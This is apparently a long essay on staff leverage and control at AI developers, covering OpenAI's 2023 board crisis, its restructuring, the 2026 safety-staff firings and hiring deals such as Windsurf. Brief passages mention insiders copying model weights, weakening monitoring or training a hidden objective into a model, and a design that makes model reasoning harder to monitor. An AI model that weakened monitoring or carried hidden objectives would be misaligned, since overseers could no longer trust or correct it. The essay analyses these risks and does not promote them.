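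Holding the combined value at 100 is also artificial, because automation would probably make the whole company more productive. If the total rose to 150, with the alternatives still at 80 and 10, the owner would get 110 and the staff 40. The staff's share would fall from 55 per cent to about 27 per cent, but the amount they receive would fall much less than the table suggests.

The example treats the staff as one party, but a single engineer among hundreds may have little leverage, because colleagues can cover the work. A few irreplaceable people have much more. *The Corporation in Finance* (Rajan, 2012) describes how a venture that depends on several irreplaceable outside contractors can suffer once it begins to succeed, because each will ask for more. Staff who threaten to leave together can create the same problem even if most of them are individually replaceable.

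Real negotiations can also go worse than those in the model. Grossman and Hart assume that both sides know the same facts and can renegotiate without cost, so the two sides always reach the deal that creates the most total value. A new controller may not know which engineers matter, offer them too little, and lose them even though both sides would have preferred that they stay.

*Assets, Attributes, and Ownership*, a critique of this branch of economics, identifies another weakness in the theory, which assumes that an owner's rights are perfectly enforced and that the owner can always keep others from using an asset. An insider who copies a model's weights can use them without the owner's permission, and the copy could make a dishonest employee worth more elsewhere.

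### How coercion could weaken a developer

A controller with enough legal power may prefer giving orders to bargaining. John Allard imagines what might happen then in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay he wrote after the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. On his personal website, Allard describes himself as an OpenAI engineer who works with the team responsible for the interface through which other companies use its models. He calls his scenario a thought experiment with invented details but real mechanisms.

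In Allard's scenario, the government first uses its priority over other customers to obtain an existing model on its own terms, but better models are available within months. It then obtains the newest one, which refuses some military and surveillance requests. Training has built these refusals into the weights, so a new contract does not remove them. The government orders the developer to train a version without them. Allard leaves the legal questions to others and assumes that a determined government would eventually get its way.

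The staff comply, but they stop working late, communicate more slowly and spend time on paperwork to protect themselves. The new version takes twice as long as usual. Over the next month, three or four important people resign. Allard expects senior alignment researchers to leave first, because the order affects their work most directly and many can afford to give up their unvested shares.

Managers then have to reorganise the teams. Newcomers take over fragile systems without knowing their history, and senior managers spend their time filling gaps. Work slows on projects unrelated to the government.

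Next, the developer struggles to raise money. It has promised to buy billions of dollars' worth of computing on the assumption that investors will keep funding it, but the departures and the risk of seizure make them less willing to. To prevent a collapse, the government guarantees the company's commitments, and in return it demands board seats, regular reports and more classified work. Security clearances divide the workforce. As the shares lose value, people who joined for the money leave too, and customers move to better products. The government ends up in control of a company that no longer makes the most advanced models.

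The early steps are the most convincing, because staff are free to leave and it is difficult to prove that somebody has stopped trying hard. The financial steps are more speculative. Investors might welcome a government guarantee and a large, reliable customer, and the company could then replace some of the people it lost. Allard gives no probabilities, and a long chain of plausible steps can still be unlikely as a whole.

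He is probably right that higher pay would not always prevent the departures. Many core researchers are already rich, he writes, and care more about the company's purpose and how interesting the work is. The worked example can include such preferences. Suppose the staff would need an extra 35 to work under a controller they distrust. Leaving is then worth 75 to them, and the two sides would have a total of 105 if they separated, so no division of 100 could make staying together worthwhile for both.

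Allard also assumes that some rivals remain free of government pressure. If the US government imposed the same conditions on every American developer, researchers could no longer escape them by changing employers, although they could still retire or move abroad. He treats an exodus to foreign developers and openly published models as one possible result.

Losing frontier research is a failure only for a controller that wants the most advanced models. A court that wants to stop a dangerous system, or a trustee who has to keep an old one running for hospitals, can tolerate that loss. Suddenly losing the operators would be a greater risk to either.

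In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier proposes turning the leading developers into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail in the financial markets. Staff would then have less leverage because rivals would be short of money too, as in the second row of the table. But public employers might still struggle to attract staff. Lockwood (2024) argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that governments cannot recruit and keep leading AI experts just by paying more.

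### Automation and the staff's leverage

The best objection to Allard's argument, which he raises himself, is that developers are trying to automate as much of their research and engineering as they can. He expects support, operations and finance jobs to shrink first, followed by software engineering. He thinks nobody inside the companies knows whether AI can replace the core researchers.

If research can be automated, power will move from a large research staff to a few executives. Allard writes that a company that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers may break under pressure, but one with 15 executives overseeing automated research would look more like a defence contractor. Governments know how to influence executives through board seats, regulation and personal liability. He therefore thinks a government might gain workable control just by waiting.

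Companies made key people replaceable long before AI. Rajan's example is Henry Ford, whose factories used parts made so precisely that workers no longer had to adjust each one to fit. Ford could then run the assembly line with moderately skilled workers instead of craftsmen. Rajan argues that young companies usually have to standardise their work like this before outside investors can have real control over them. He adds that standardising tends to make companies less able to innovate. An AI developer could face the same problem if it automated its routine work at the expense of the people who have new ideas.

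Automation might also leave fewer staff, each with more leverage. Allard concedes that the last 50 employees could remain impossible to replace. They would find it easier to act together than a staff of thousands, and each would probably have access to more of the company's systems. His example of automation is MacroHard, xAI's attempt to automate software and office work. This appears to be the project that stopped shortly after its leader left, so it may have depended on one person even though it was meant to reduce dependence on people.

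A government can wait for automation to weaken the staff's position if it wants capable models in a few years, but not if it has to deal with a dangerous model this week.

### The case for replacing the staff

The staff's knowledge is a reason to keep them, but a controller who has just removed a chief executive for concealing bad test results may see them as part of the problem. If engineers had come to regard safety tests as a formality, that attitude could easily outlast the chief executive, because new recruits would pick it up from the colleagues who trained them.

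In the worked example, keeping the staff is worth 30 more than parting with them. If the controller expects the staff's habits to cause more than 30 in extra harm, replacing them is better. The answer can depend on whose losses count, because a private buyer might ignore damage to the public. A regulator would include that damage and could reasonably want to replace a team that the buyer would keep.

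Staff may also remain loyal to a leader who has left. That person can offer them jobs or take them to a rival, which makes it easier for hundreds of people to threaten to leave at once, as OpenAI's staff did by letter in 2023. The staff may be right that the board has made a mistake. But if directors always gave in to such threats, they could never dismiss a popular chief executive, however good their reasons.

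The quiet resistance in Allard's scenario would be just as effective against a legitimate order. Suppose a court tells a developer to make its model refuse requests for help with biological weapons, and the engineers consider the order an insult. They could deliver the change late, or do the minimum that the wording requires. Since staff can use delay to obstruct a responsible controller as well as to protect the public from a reckless one, anyone who relies on them as a safeguard has to believe that their judgement is better than the controller's.

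The most serious danger is that somebody misuses their legitimate access to a system, which security specialists call an insider threat. At an AI developer, such a person might copy the weights, weaken the monitoring or train a hidden objective into the next model. Employees who expect to lose their jobs may have a new motive to do this, and those who run the system are well placed to conceal it. Rajan notes a commercial version of the risk, in which a collaborator takes a venture's critical resources and starts a competitor.

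*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI developer. If so, a controller who kept the whole staff would also keep the spies. But this claim is a judgement rather than an established fact, and no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025. Replacing the staff en masse would also be risky, because a company that hires hundreds of people quickly has little time to vet them.

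Economic theory supports replacing staff where their work is easy to hand over. Grossman and Hart assume that an owner can choose among many subordinates to carry out a decision, so none of them can refuse or argue about terms. That assumption may be realistic for an operator who follows a well-written procedure on standard equipment, but it is less realistic for the people who designed a company's training methods. According to Allard, Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and had still not rejoined the top American developers when he wrote.

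Meta's experience also suggests a limit to the staff's leverage. If much of their value comes from working with each other, those who leave separately will be less productive elsewhere, and rivals should eventually pay them less.

### Choosing whom to keep, and for how long

The case for keeping staff is strong when the owners, the board or the finances caused the failure and the staff had no part in it. It is stronger if the staff have written little down, rivals are eager to hire them, and the service cannot safely stop. A controller should lean towards replacing them when there is evidence against them and competent successors are ready, or when the system can stay off while new people learn it.

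These conditions will often differ within one company. Hart and Moore point out that an owner can dismiss staff selectively. Here, the owner can remove the managers who concealed the test results and keep the operators who knew nothing about them. Colleagues may see the dismissals as unfair and leave too. A controller can reduce this risk by explaining the reasons and moving quickly, so that the remaining staff do not spend months wondering who will be next.

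Often a controller doesn't trust the existing staff enough to keep them indefinitely but doesn't know enough to manage without them. It can then keep them for a fixed period under supervision while successors learn the work. The economics of this arrangement depend on what everyone expects to happen when the period ends.

Suppose a good handover would raise the value of the assets alone from 30 to 50, as in the third row of the table. If the staff hoped to stay for good, teaching successors would cut their share from 55 to 45, so they would have a reason to teach badly. If both sides already knew that the staff were leaving, the handover would make the owner 20 better off, and the staff would lose only their time and effort. A bonus below 20 could then satisfy both. A controller who wants a proper handover should therefore be honest about the leaving date and pay for the teaching.

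The timing of the bonus matters too. In Hart and Moore's model, an entrepreneur can commit his work only one period ahead, and an engineer's promise to stay for a year is no more reliable. An engineer who receives the whole bonus on the first day can resign on the second. Paying in stages makes more sense, with a large part due after the successors have run the system without help.

Supervision has to limit what the outgoing staff can do without preventing them from doing their jobs. The controller could block bulk copying, store the activity logs where the team cannot alter them, and require a second person to approve any change to the weights. The supervisors need enough expertise to understand what they are approving. Heavy checks could provoke the slowdown that Allard describes, so it makes sense to concentrate them on the few actions that could do lasting damage.

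The length of the overlap is harder to settle. Successors can learn the daily routine in weeks, but they may not see a rare failure for a year. The controller can rehearse some failures, for example by asking the successors to restore the service from stored weights while the old team watches. A longer overlap gives the successors more time to learn, but it also lets people whose trustworthiness is in doubt keep their access for longer.

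Temporary retention is unsuitable for anyone the controller has specific grounds to suspect of sabotage or theft. That person should lose access immediately, even if the service has to stop until someone else can run it.

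## OpenAI's board crisis and its aftermath

OpenAI's directors used their legal control of the company to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him had lost their seats. Staff had helped to overturn the decision, although they owned none of the company's models.

### Five days in November 2023

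OpenAI was then a non-profit whose board controlled a commercial subsidiary. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the subsidiary but had no seat on the board. The six directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

Brockman was not at the meeting where the other directors removed Altman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025). They also removed Brockman as chairman but kept him as president, and he resigned the same day. According to Brockman, the only manager who knew in advance was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board made interim chief executive.

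By Saturday, the directors reportedly wanted Altman and Brockman back because investors and employees were pressing them, but no deal followed. On Sunday the board replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming service Twitch, and she returned to her old post. Overnight, Microsoft announced that the two men would lead its new AI research lab.

On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter to the board threatening to resign and move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then stepped down. Murati's signature was first. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed.

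Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures that day, out of 700 employees. Mint's *From Jensen Huang to Steve Jobs* (2026) gives more than 700 out of roughly 770, without saying when. People were still signing on Monday, which probably explains part of the difference, but the two sources also disagree about the size of the staff. On either count, at least nine in ten employees had signed.

OpenAI announced an agreement in principle late on Tuesday, and Altman and Brockman returned the next day. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to remain. The staff did not get everything they had asked for, because D'Angelo stayed, neither Altman nor Brockman regained a seat, and Altman accepted an independent review of what had happened.

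### Why the board gave way

The letter did not bind the directors. They could have kept Shear in office and let people resign. The company would still have owned its model weights, but it would have had almost nobody to run or improve them.

A threat by several hundred people to resign is normally weak because each of them has to find another job. Microsoft solved that problem in a few hours. The employees wrote that it had assured them there were jobs for everyone, and its chief technology officer publicly offered to match their pay. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to its technology, so the staff could have continued much of the same work there. Its offer improved what the staff could get by leaving and reduced what the board would still have if they went.

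The employees' threat to move to Microsoft may have been partly a bluff. In December 2023, Business Insider reported that many of them had not wanted to work there. The directors could not have tested the threat without risking the whole company.

Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They had been about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. His return offered the best chance of saving it, which mattered especially to employees with most of their wealth in OpenAI shares.

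The directors also gave the staff little reason to take their side, because they accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving an example. Employees therefore had to judge the decision mostly by how the board had carried it out, and they wrote that the directors had "jeopardized all of this work". A fuller explanation might have divided the staff, but it could hardly have won over everyone, since many had joined because of Altman and barely knew the outside directors.

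The board had no successor the staff would follow. Murati, its first choice, joined the revolt. Sutskever later testified that over that weekend the directors had discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, but practical obstacles ended the idea. Anthropic could have supplied managers who knew how to run such a company, but probably not enough engineers to replace OpenAI's.

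### The former directors' account

Toner gave her account in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied. She said the directors had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures on several occasions.

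According to Toner, two executives told the board in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman, and provided screenshots and documents. Her account fits a later New Yorker investigation, summarised by Mint, which reported that Sutskever had compiled internal documents accusing Altman of lying to the board and the staff.

Toner said the directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine them as soon as he heard of it. That does not explain why they said so little after removing him. She also thought the letter exaggerated his support. She said employees believed they had to choose between Altman's immediate return and the destruction of the company, and some feared he would retaliate if they opposed him.

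The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the old directors had not expected their decision to destabilise the company. Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI published the summary.

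Taylor relied on the review when he rejected Toner's criticism. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the documents. The summary and Toner's account also conflict less than they seem to. A board with no complaint about any particular product may still be unable to oversee safety if it can't believe what the chief executive tells it about the company's procedures.

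### The letter as evidence about safety

The signatures are good evidence that most employees preferred Altman's return to the collapse of OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that he had been honest or that the company was being careful enough. According to Fan and Nguyen, the signers rejected claims that OpenAI was moving too fast without considering safety. But most had not seen the documents the directors relied on, and all signed in front of their colleagues. Nobody can tell from the names alone who was persuaded, who wanted the share sale and who was afraid to refuse.

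Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's long-term safety team, did not side with the board either. Their team, called superalignment, worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. Leike publicly called on the directors to resign. He may have thought the safety work had a better chance at a functioning OpenAI than at a ruined one or inside Microsoft. Six months later, both he and Sutskever had left OpenAI.

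### Safety staff leave in 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and distributed its work across the company. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes Leike as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's computing when setting it up in 2023.

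Altman and Brockman replied that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wrote that they did not yet know when future models would meet their standard for release and that delays would be acceptable, but they did not restore the team.

Others then left, including Schulman, who moved to Anthropic. Miles Brundage, who advised on OpenAI's readiness for much more capable AI, left in October. Until that May, OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox exposed it. The silence of people who had left earlier is therefore weak evidence of what they thought.

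The board crisis may not have caused these departures. Leike complained about resources, and rivals were hiring. But the staff's victory in 2023 had preserved the company without settling how much priority it would give safety. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had lost many of the people who could have told a future controller whether its safeguards were adequate.

### The attorneys general's conditions

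In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control. A public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit, would run the business. The non-profit would keep a minority of the shares and fund projects in health, education and science.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object to the restructuring because they supervise charities in their states. They agreed not to oppose a revised plan after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions, and the restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. Not For Private Gain, which criticized the original proposal, quotes the main terms in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

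| Decision | Who can take it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the release of a model | The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee | Must concern safety or security |
| Appoint the company's directors | The non-profit | Most directors must be independent |
| Remove the company's directors | The non-profit, or a two-thirds vote of shareholders | Other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in a year |
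| Dismiss the chief executive | The company's board | The non-profit can replace directors who refuse |
| Change the company's ownership | The company, with any approvals the law requires | 21 days' notice to the attorneys general |

The committee can stop a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They can also consider profit on other questions. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as AI that could do most economically valuable work better than people.

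In 2023 the board's main means of control was to dismiss the chief executive, and when it dismissed Altman, most of the company turned against it. The committee can now block a single model without dismissing him. Employees would have less reason to revolt, although those with shares could still lose money if the committee blocked an important product.

The committee would still need determination to use this power. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast recorded a week after the restructuring, describes the committee as four part-time members with no permanent staff. On the podcast, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write the critics' statement, doubts that volunteers would find it easy to stop a product worth billions, and he wants the committee to hire its own experts. The conditions let the non-profit obtain research, models and access to employees from the company, so a willing committee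 could get the facts it needs.

Its members also have divided loyalties. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of the non-profit's directors also sat on the company's board. The committee's chair must be a non-profit director with no seat on the company's board, but the other members can sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain adds that the non-profit will receive more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. The non-profit, which is meant to restrain OpenAI, therefore has an interest in the company's rapid growth.

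The attorneys general can watch for such problems. They are entitled to meet senior executives every quarter and members of the non-profit's board twice a year, and they can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine a proposed change of control. If the non-profit's directors ignored their duty to the public, the attorneys general could go to court. Court action is slower than a board vote, but it is harder for employees to defeat because a state official does not depend on them to keep the company running.

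### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. He asked a federal court to remove both men, reverse the restructuring, and order the return of more than $130 billion to the non-profit (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

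Musk lost his lawsuit on 18 May 2026. An advisory jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to decide that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known of the conduct since 2021.

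The court therefore ordered nothing that affected control of OpenAI. It also didn't decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity. Musk announced an appeal, and an antitrust claim about OpenAI's and Microsoft's fundraising was still open in May, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

If Musk had won everything he asked for, the judge would have faced the same problem as the old board. She could have ordered Altman and Brockman to leave, but she could not have made the staff stay without them. In *All of Musk's claims in lawsuit against OpenAI rejected in federal trial*, De Vynck also expected that returning all the shares to the non-profit would have paralysed the company, which relies on investors' money to pay its employees and train its models.

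### Three dismissals in 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had also brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact. Wang managed safety programmes, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

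OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of giving an outside safety researcher details of its model designs. In September, security officers asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. Some had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

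The inquiry reportedly began after The Information, a technology news site, published an article on 1 September about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. The design was said to improve performance but make the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. Researchers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The three had argued inside OpenAI for preserving researchers' ability to do this.

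On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's directors and its safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They denied leaking to The Information and said their contact with outsiders had been part of their work. They asked the company to honour its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its researchers talk freely with other safety organisations. They also wrote that the way OpenAI had spoken about the dismissals had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak".

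Their accounts differ. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. Wang said it accused her of opening an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds that she told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message.

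OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. Their statement did not identify that further breach. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. They agreed that the industry should preserve the ability to monitor its models, and said OpenAI was completing contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

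No one can verify either account without the evidence from the investigation. Disappearing messages could point to a leak or to an ordinary wish for privacy. OpenAI did have a secret to protect. Anthropic, which was about to give METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees, also told its people not to share model designs. But because OpenAI refuses to give details, its remaining safety staff must guess which conversations could get them fired. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thought most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, and noted that current employees had said nothing.

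The law probably does not protect the three. According to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report a problem within their company, but not those who tell a private organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Bullock's view that such disclosures probably should not be protected. None of the committee's published powers expressly covers the dismissal of safety staff. The committee can halt a model, but it may learn that a model needs halting only if someone inside the company reports it.

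When colleagues were accused of leaking secrets, other employees did not threaten to resign en masse as they had for Altman, even though researchers had plenty of influence at the time. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman had just cancelled a $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some employees had criticised. Staff had also helped to move OpenAI towards supporting regulation. They could press the company on its policies at little personal risk, but defending the accused colleagues was more dangerous, and no other company had offered jobs to the whole staff.

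### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

Observer's *Why Nvidia's Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026) reports a similar reversal a month later at Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models. According to the article, the board accepted the resignation of Jensen Huang, who had led the company for more than three decades, on 11 November 2026 and voted to reinstate him on 22 November.

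Employees campaigned for Huang's return. By 16 November, 8,583 people describing themselves as current staff, equivalent to about a fifth of the workforce, had signed an open letter, according to Financial Express' *'Bring Jensen back'*. A senior employee, Nader Khalil, wrote to the board that "irreplaceable talent" was thinking of leaving. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Board Warned of ‘Irreplaceable’ Talent Loss in Employee Letter* reports that the directors were not considering Huang's return at that point. On 17 November the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said publicly that the board would not bring him back.

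Nvidia's shares kept falling, and the White House stepped in. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* describes a weekend of calls in which President Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board. They told the directors that Huang was not a target of the Justice Department and that the government did not consider his return a security risk. The directors questioned Huang for hours that Sunday and then voted unanimously to reinstate him.

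Trump claimed to have convinced the board. He had an interest in taking the credit, and CBS News reports that the board was privately telling the White House it was serious about Huang's return before the weekend began. By then the shares had lost roughly 30 per cent since Huang's resignation. In a Wall Street Journal interview that appears in Mint's *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back*, Trump said that an earlier attempt might have failed. The fall in the share price probably made the directors willing to reconsider, and the government's pressure and assurances then settled the matter. The staff added to the pressure, but the board had already refused them once.

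Nvidia's employees had less leverage than OpenAI's. A fifth of them signed their open letter, compared with at least nine-tenths at OpenAI. In it, they asked for Huang's return, an inquiry and an explanation, but did not threaten to move together to another employer. The government had no legal power to choose Nvidia's chief executive, but it could remove the directors' main stated worry by declaring Huang safe. John Coffee, a professor at Columbia Law School, concluded that the White House was effectively running the board, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers*.

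The boards of OpenAI and Nvidia both took back their chief executives before finishing their investigations of them. WilmerHale reported on Altman more than three months after his return. When Huang returned to Nvidia's headquarters, a committee of directors was still examining whether he had shared company or national security secrets with Alice Huang.

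## Acquisitions and hiring deals

Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff lapsed when Altman returned in November 2023. Four months later, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI without buying the company. In summer 2024, Amazon made a similar deal with the start-up Adept, and Google made one with Character AI.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company first offers jobs to a start-up's founders and the colleagues they most want to bring. These people know the start-up's trade secrets, so the start-up also grants a licence that lets the new employer use its technology without being sued. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can keep using its models and code and license them to others.

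In an ordinary purchase the buyer pays the shareholders, but in a hiring deal the large company pays a licence fee to the start-up, whose board can pass most of it on to investors. The staff who move sign new contracts, which often include shares in the large company. Everyone else still works for the start-up, which keeps its name, product, customers and debts but needs a new chief executive.

Inflection had about 70 employees and a chatbot called Pi, designed for friendly conversation. In March 2024 its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, became head of a new division called Microsoft AI. The products that moved under him included the Copilot assistant and the Bing search engine (Bowden, *DeepMind co-founder joins Microsoft to lead Copilot development*). Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million: $620 million to license its technology and $30 million for a promise not to sue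 over the hiring. Inflection's investors reportedly got back between 1.1 and 1.5 times their investment.

This arrangement is faster for both sides. The large company doesn't take over the start-up's debts or lawsuits, and in the United States it can often avoid the antitrust notice and waiting period that a purchase would require. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has since made it less certain that such deals will avoid merger review. In September 2024 it decided that hiring Inflection's team, with its know-how and a licence to Inflection's technology, amounted to a merger it could review. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor in Britain.

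Pi stayed in service after the team that had been improving it left, but Inflection limited free use of it in August 2024. Under a new chief executive, Sean White, the company turned to business customers and stopped competing to build the most advanced models.

Inflection's safety promises also remained with the company. In May 2024, two months after most of its staff had left, Inflection joined Microsoft and other developers in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to assess their most advanced models for severe risks and to set limits they would not cross. But by then, most of the people who knew Inflection's models well enough to test them worked for Microsoft.

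### Windsurf's three buyers

OpenAI agreed in the spring of 2025 to buy Windsurf, a coding start-up, for about $3 billion, but the purchase never took place. In June, amid reports of the planned sale, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to its Claude models, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. Windsurf, which had built much of its product on other companies' models, lost part of its supply because of the deal.

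OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate with Windsurf ran out on Friday 11 July. Within hours, Google announced that it had hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of their researchers. Google also took a non-exclusive licence to some of Windsurf's technology but bought no shares. Jeff Wang, who had run the business side, became Windsurf's interim chief executive. Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, contacted him that evening, and the two companies signed an agreement on Monday morning.

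The sums and headcounts in the table are mostly figures that news outlets reported from unnamed sources.

| Group | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and chosen researchers | About 40 | Joined Google and shared about $1.2 billion in pay and shares |
| Investors | | Received about $1.2 billion of Google's money |
| Remaining staff | Just over 200 | Joined Cognition, which bought the company for about $250 million |
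| Staff whom Cognition dismissed in August | 30 | Left three weeks after the purchase |
| Staff to whom Cognition then offered pay to leave | About 200 | Could take nine months' salary or stay on Cognition's terms |

Cognition treated the remaining staff generously at first, giving all of them a share of the proceeds and letting them keep shares they would otherwise have had to earn by staying longer. In August it offered to pay people to leave, the reverse of a retention agreement, and told those who wanted to stay to expect six days in the office and more than 80 hours of work a week. The offer probably removed people who would soon have left anyway, but Cognition may also have lost experienced engineers who had families or other job offers.

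Google paid almost ten times as much for about 40 people and a licence as Cognition paid for Windsurf itself, including its product and its other 200 employees. This difference may overstate how much of a developer's value a few people hold. Cognition made its deal over a weekend, just after Windsurf had lost its leaders, so Windsurf was in no position to hold out for a better price. Google's payment also covered technology, and may have included a premium for keeping the team away from OpenAI. The two prices add up to about $2.65 billion, not far below what OpenAI had agreed to pay for the whole company.

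Windsurf's customers did fairly well. The editor stayed in service, and Anthropic restored full access to Claude once Cognition was the buyer. Cognition said in September 2025 that its sales to large businesses had grown by more than 30 per cent since the purchase, but it was raising money at the time and had an incentive to give a flattering figure. In November Google released Antigravity, a competing coding tool from a team that included Mohan and other original designers of Windsurf.

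Public accounts of that weekend are about pay and jobs, and do not establish who was watching for misuse while Windsurf had an interim chief executive and an uncertain future. A tool like Windsurf can read and change a customer's private code, so a security lapse could do real damage.

### xAI after its co-founders left

SpaceX completed its takeover of xAI on 2 February 2026, in a merger that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to AI Central. Musk stayed in charge, but five of xAI's eleven other co-founders left within about six weeks.

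Four of the nine left before the merger. Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI in 2024, and Christian Szegedy left in February 2025. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm with an interest in AI safety, and in January 2026 Greg Yang stepped back because of illness. The merger therefore cannot explain all nine departures, though they became much more frequent after it.

Musk attributed the departures to xAI having outgrown its old structure. He told staff that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones, and he divided the company into four groups, including one for the Grok chatbot and one for coding. A reorganisation can cause departures, but managers can also use it as a polite explanation for departures they did not want. A month later, Musk admitted that xAI needed rebuilding, which makes it hard to believe that everything was going to plan.

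In May, SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic at Colossus, xAI's giant data centre. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) suggested that xAI might be giving up the contest to build the most advanced models. That was a reasonable reading, since a developer short of computing power would not normally rent it to a rival.

But on 12 August the division released Grok 4.6. According to The Signal, a newsletter, the model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an independent index of model capability, behind only two Anthropic models. It was also much cheaper to use than any of those three. OpenAI released a stronger model three weeks later, but xAI was clearly still competing with the leading developers.

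Grok's recovery is the best evidence among these cases that a developer can lose nearly all its founders and still build competitive models. But xAI had one of the world's largest data centres, a very rich owner and other companies to borrow engineers from. By March it had also begun recruiting senior engineers from Cursor, according to a headline cited by the investor Tunguz. A bankrupt developer or a government agency would have few of these resources.

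The index measures how well a model performs tasks, so it cannot show whether anyone had taken over the safety work that Jimmy Ba led until February.

### Manus and the attempt to reverse a sale

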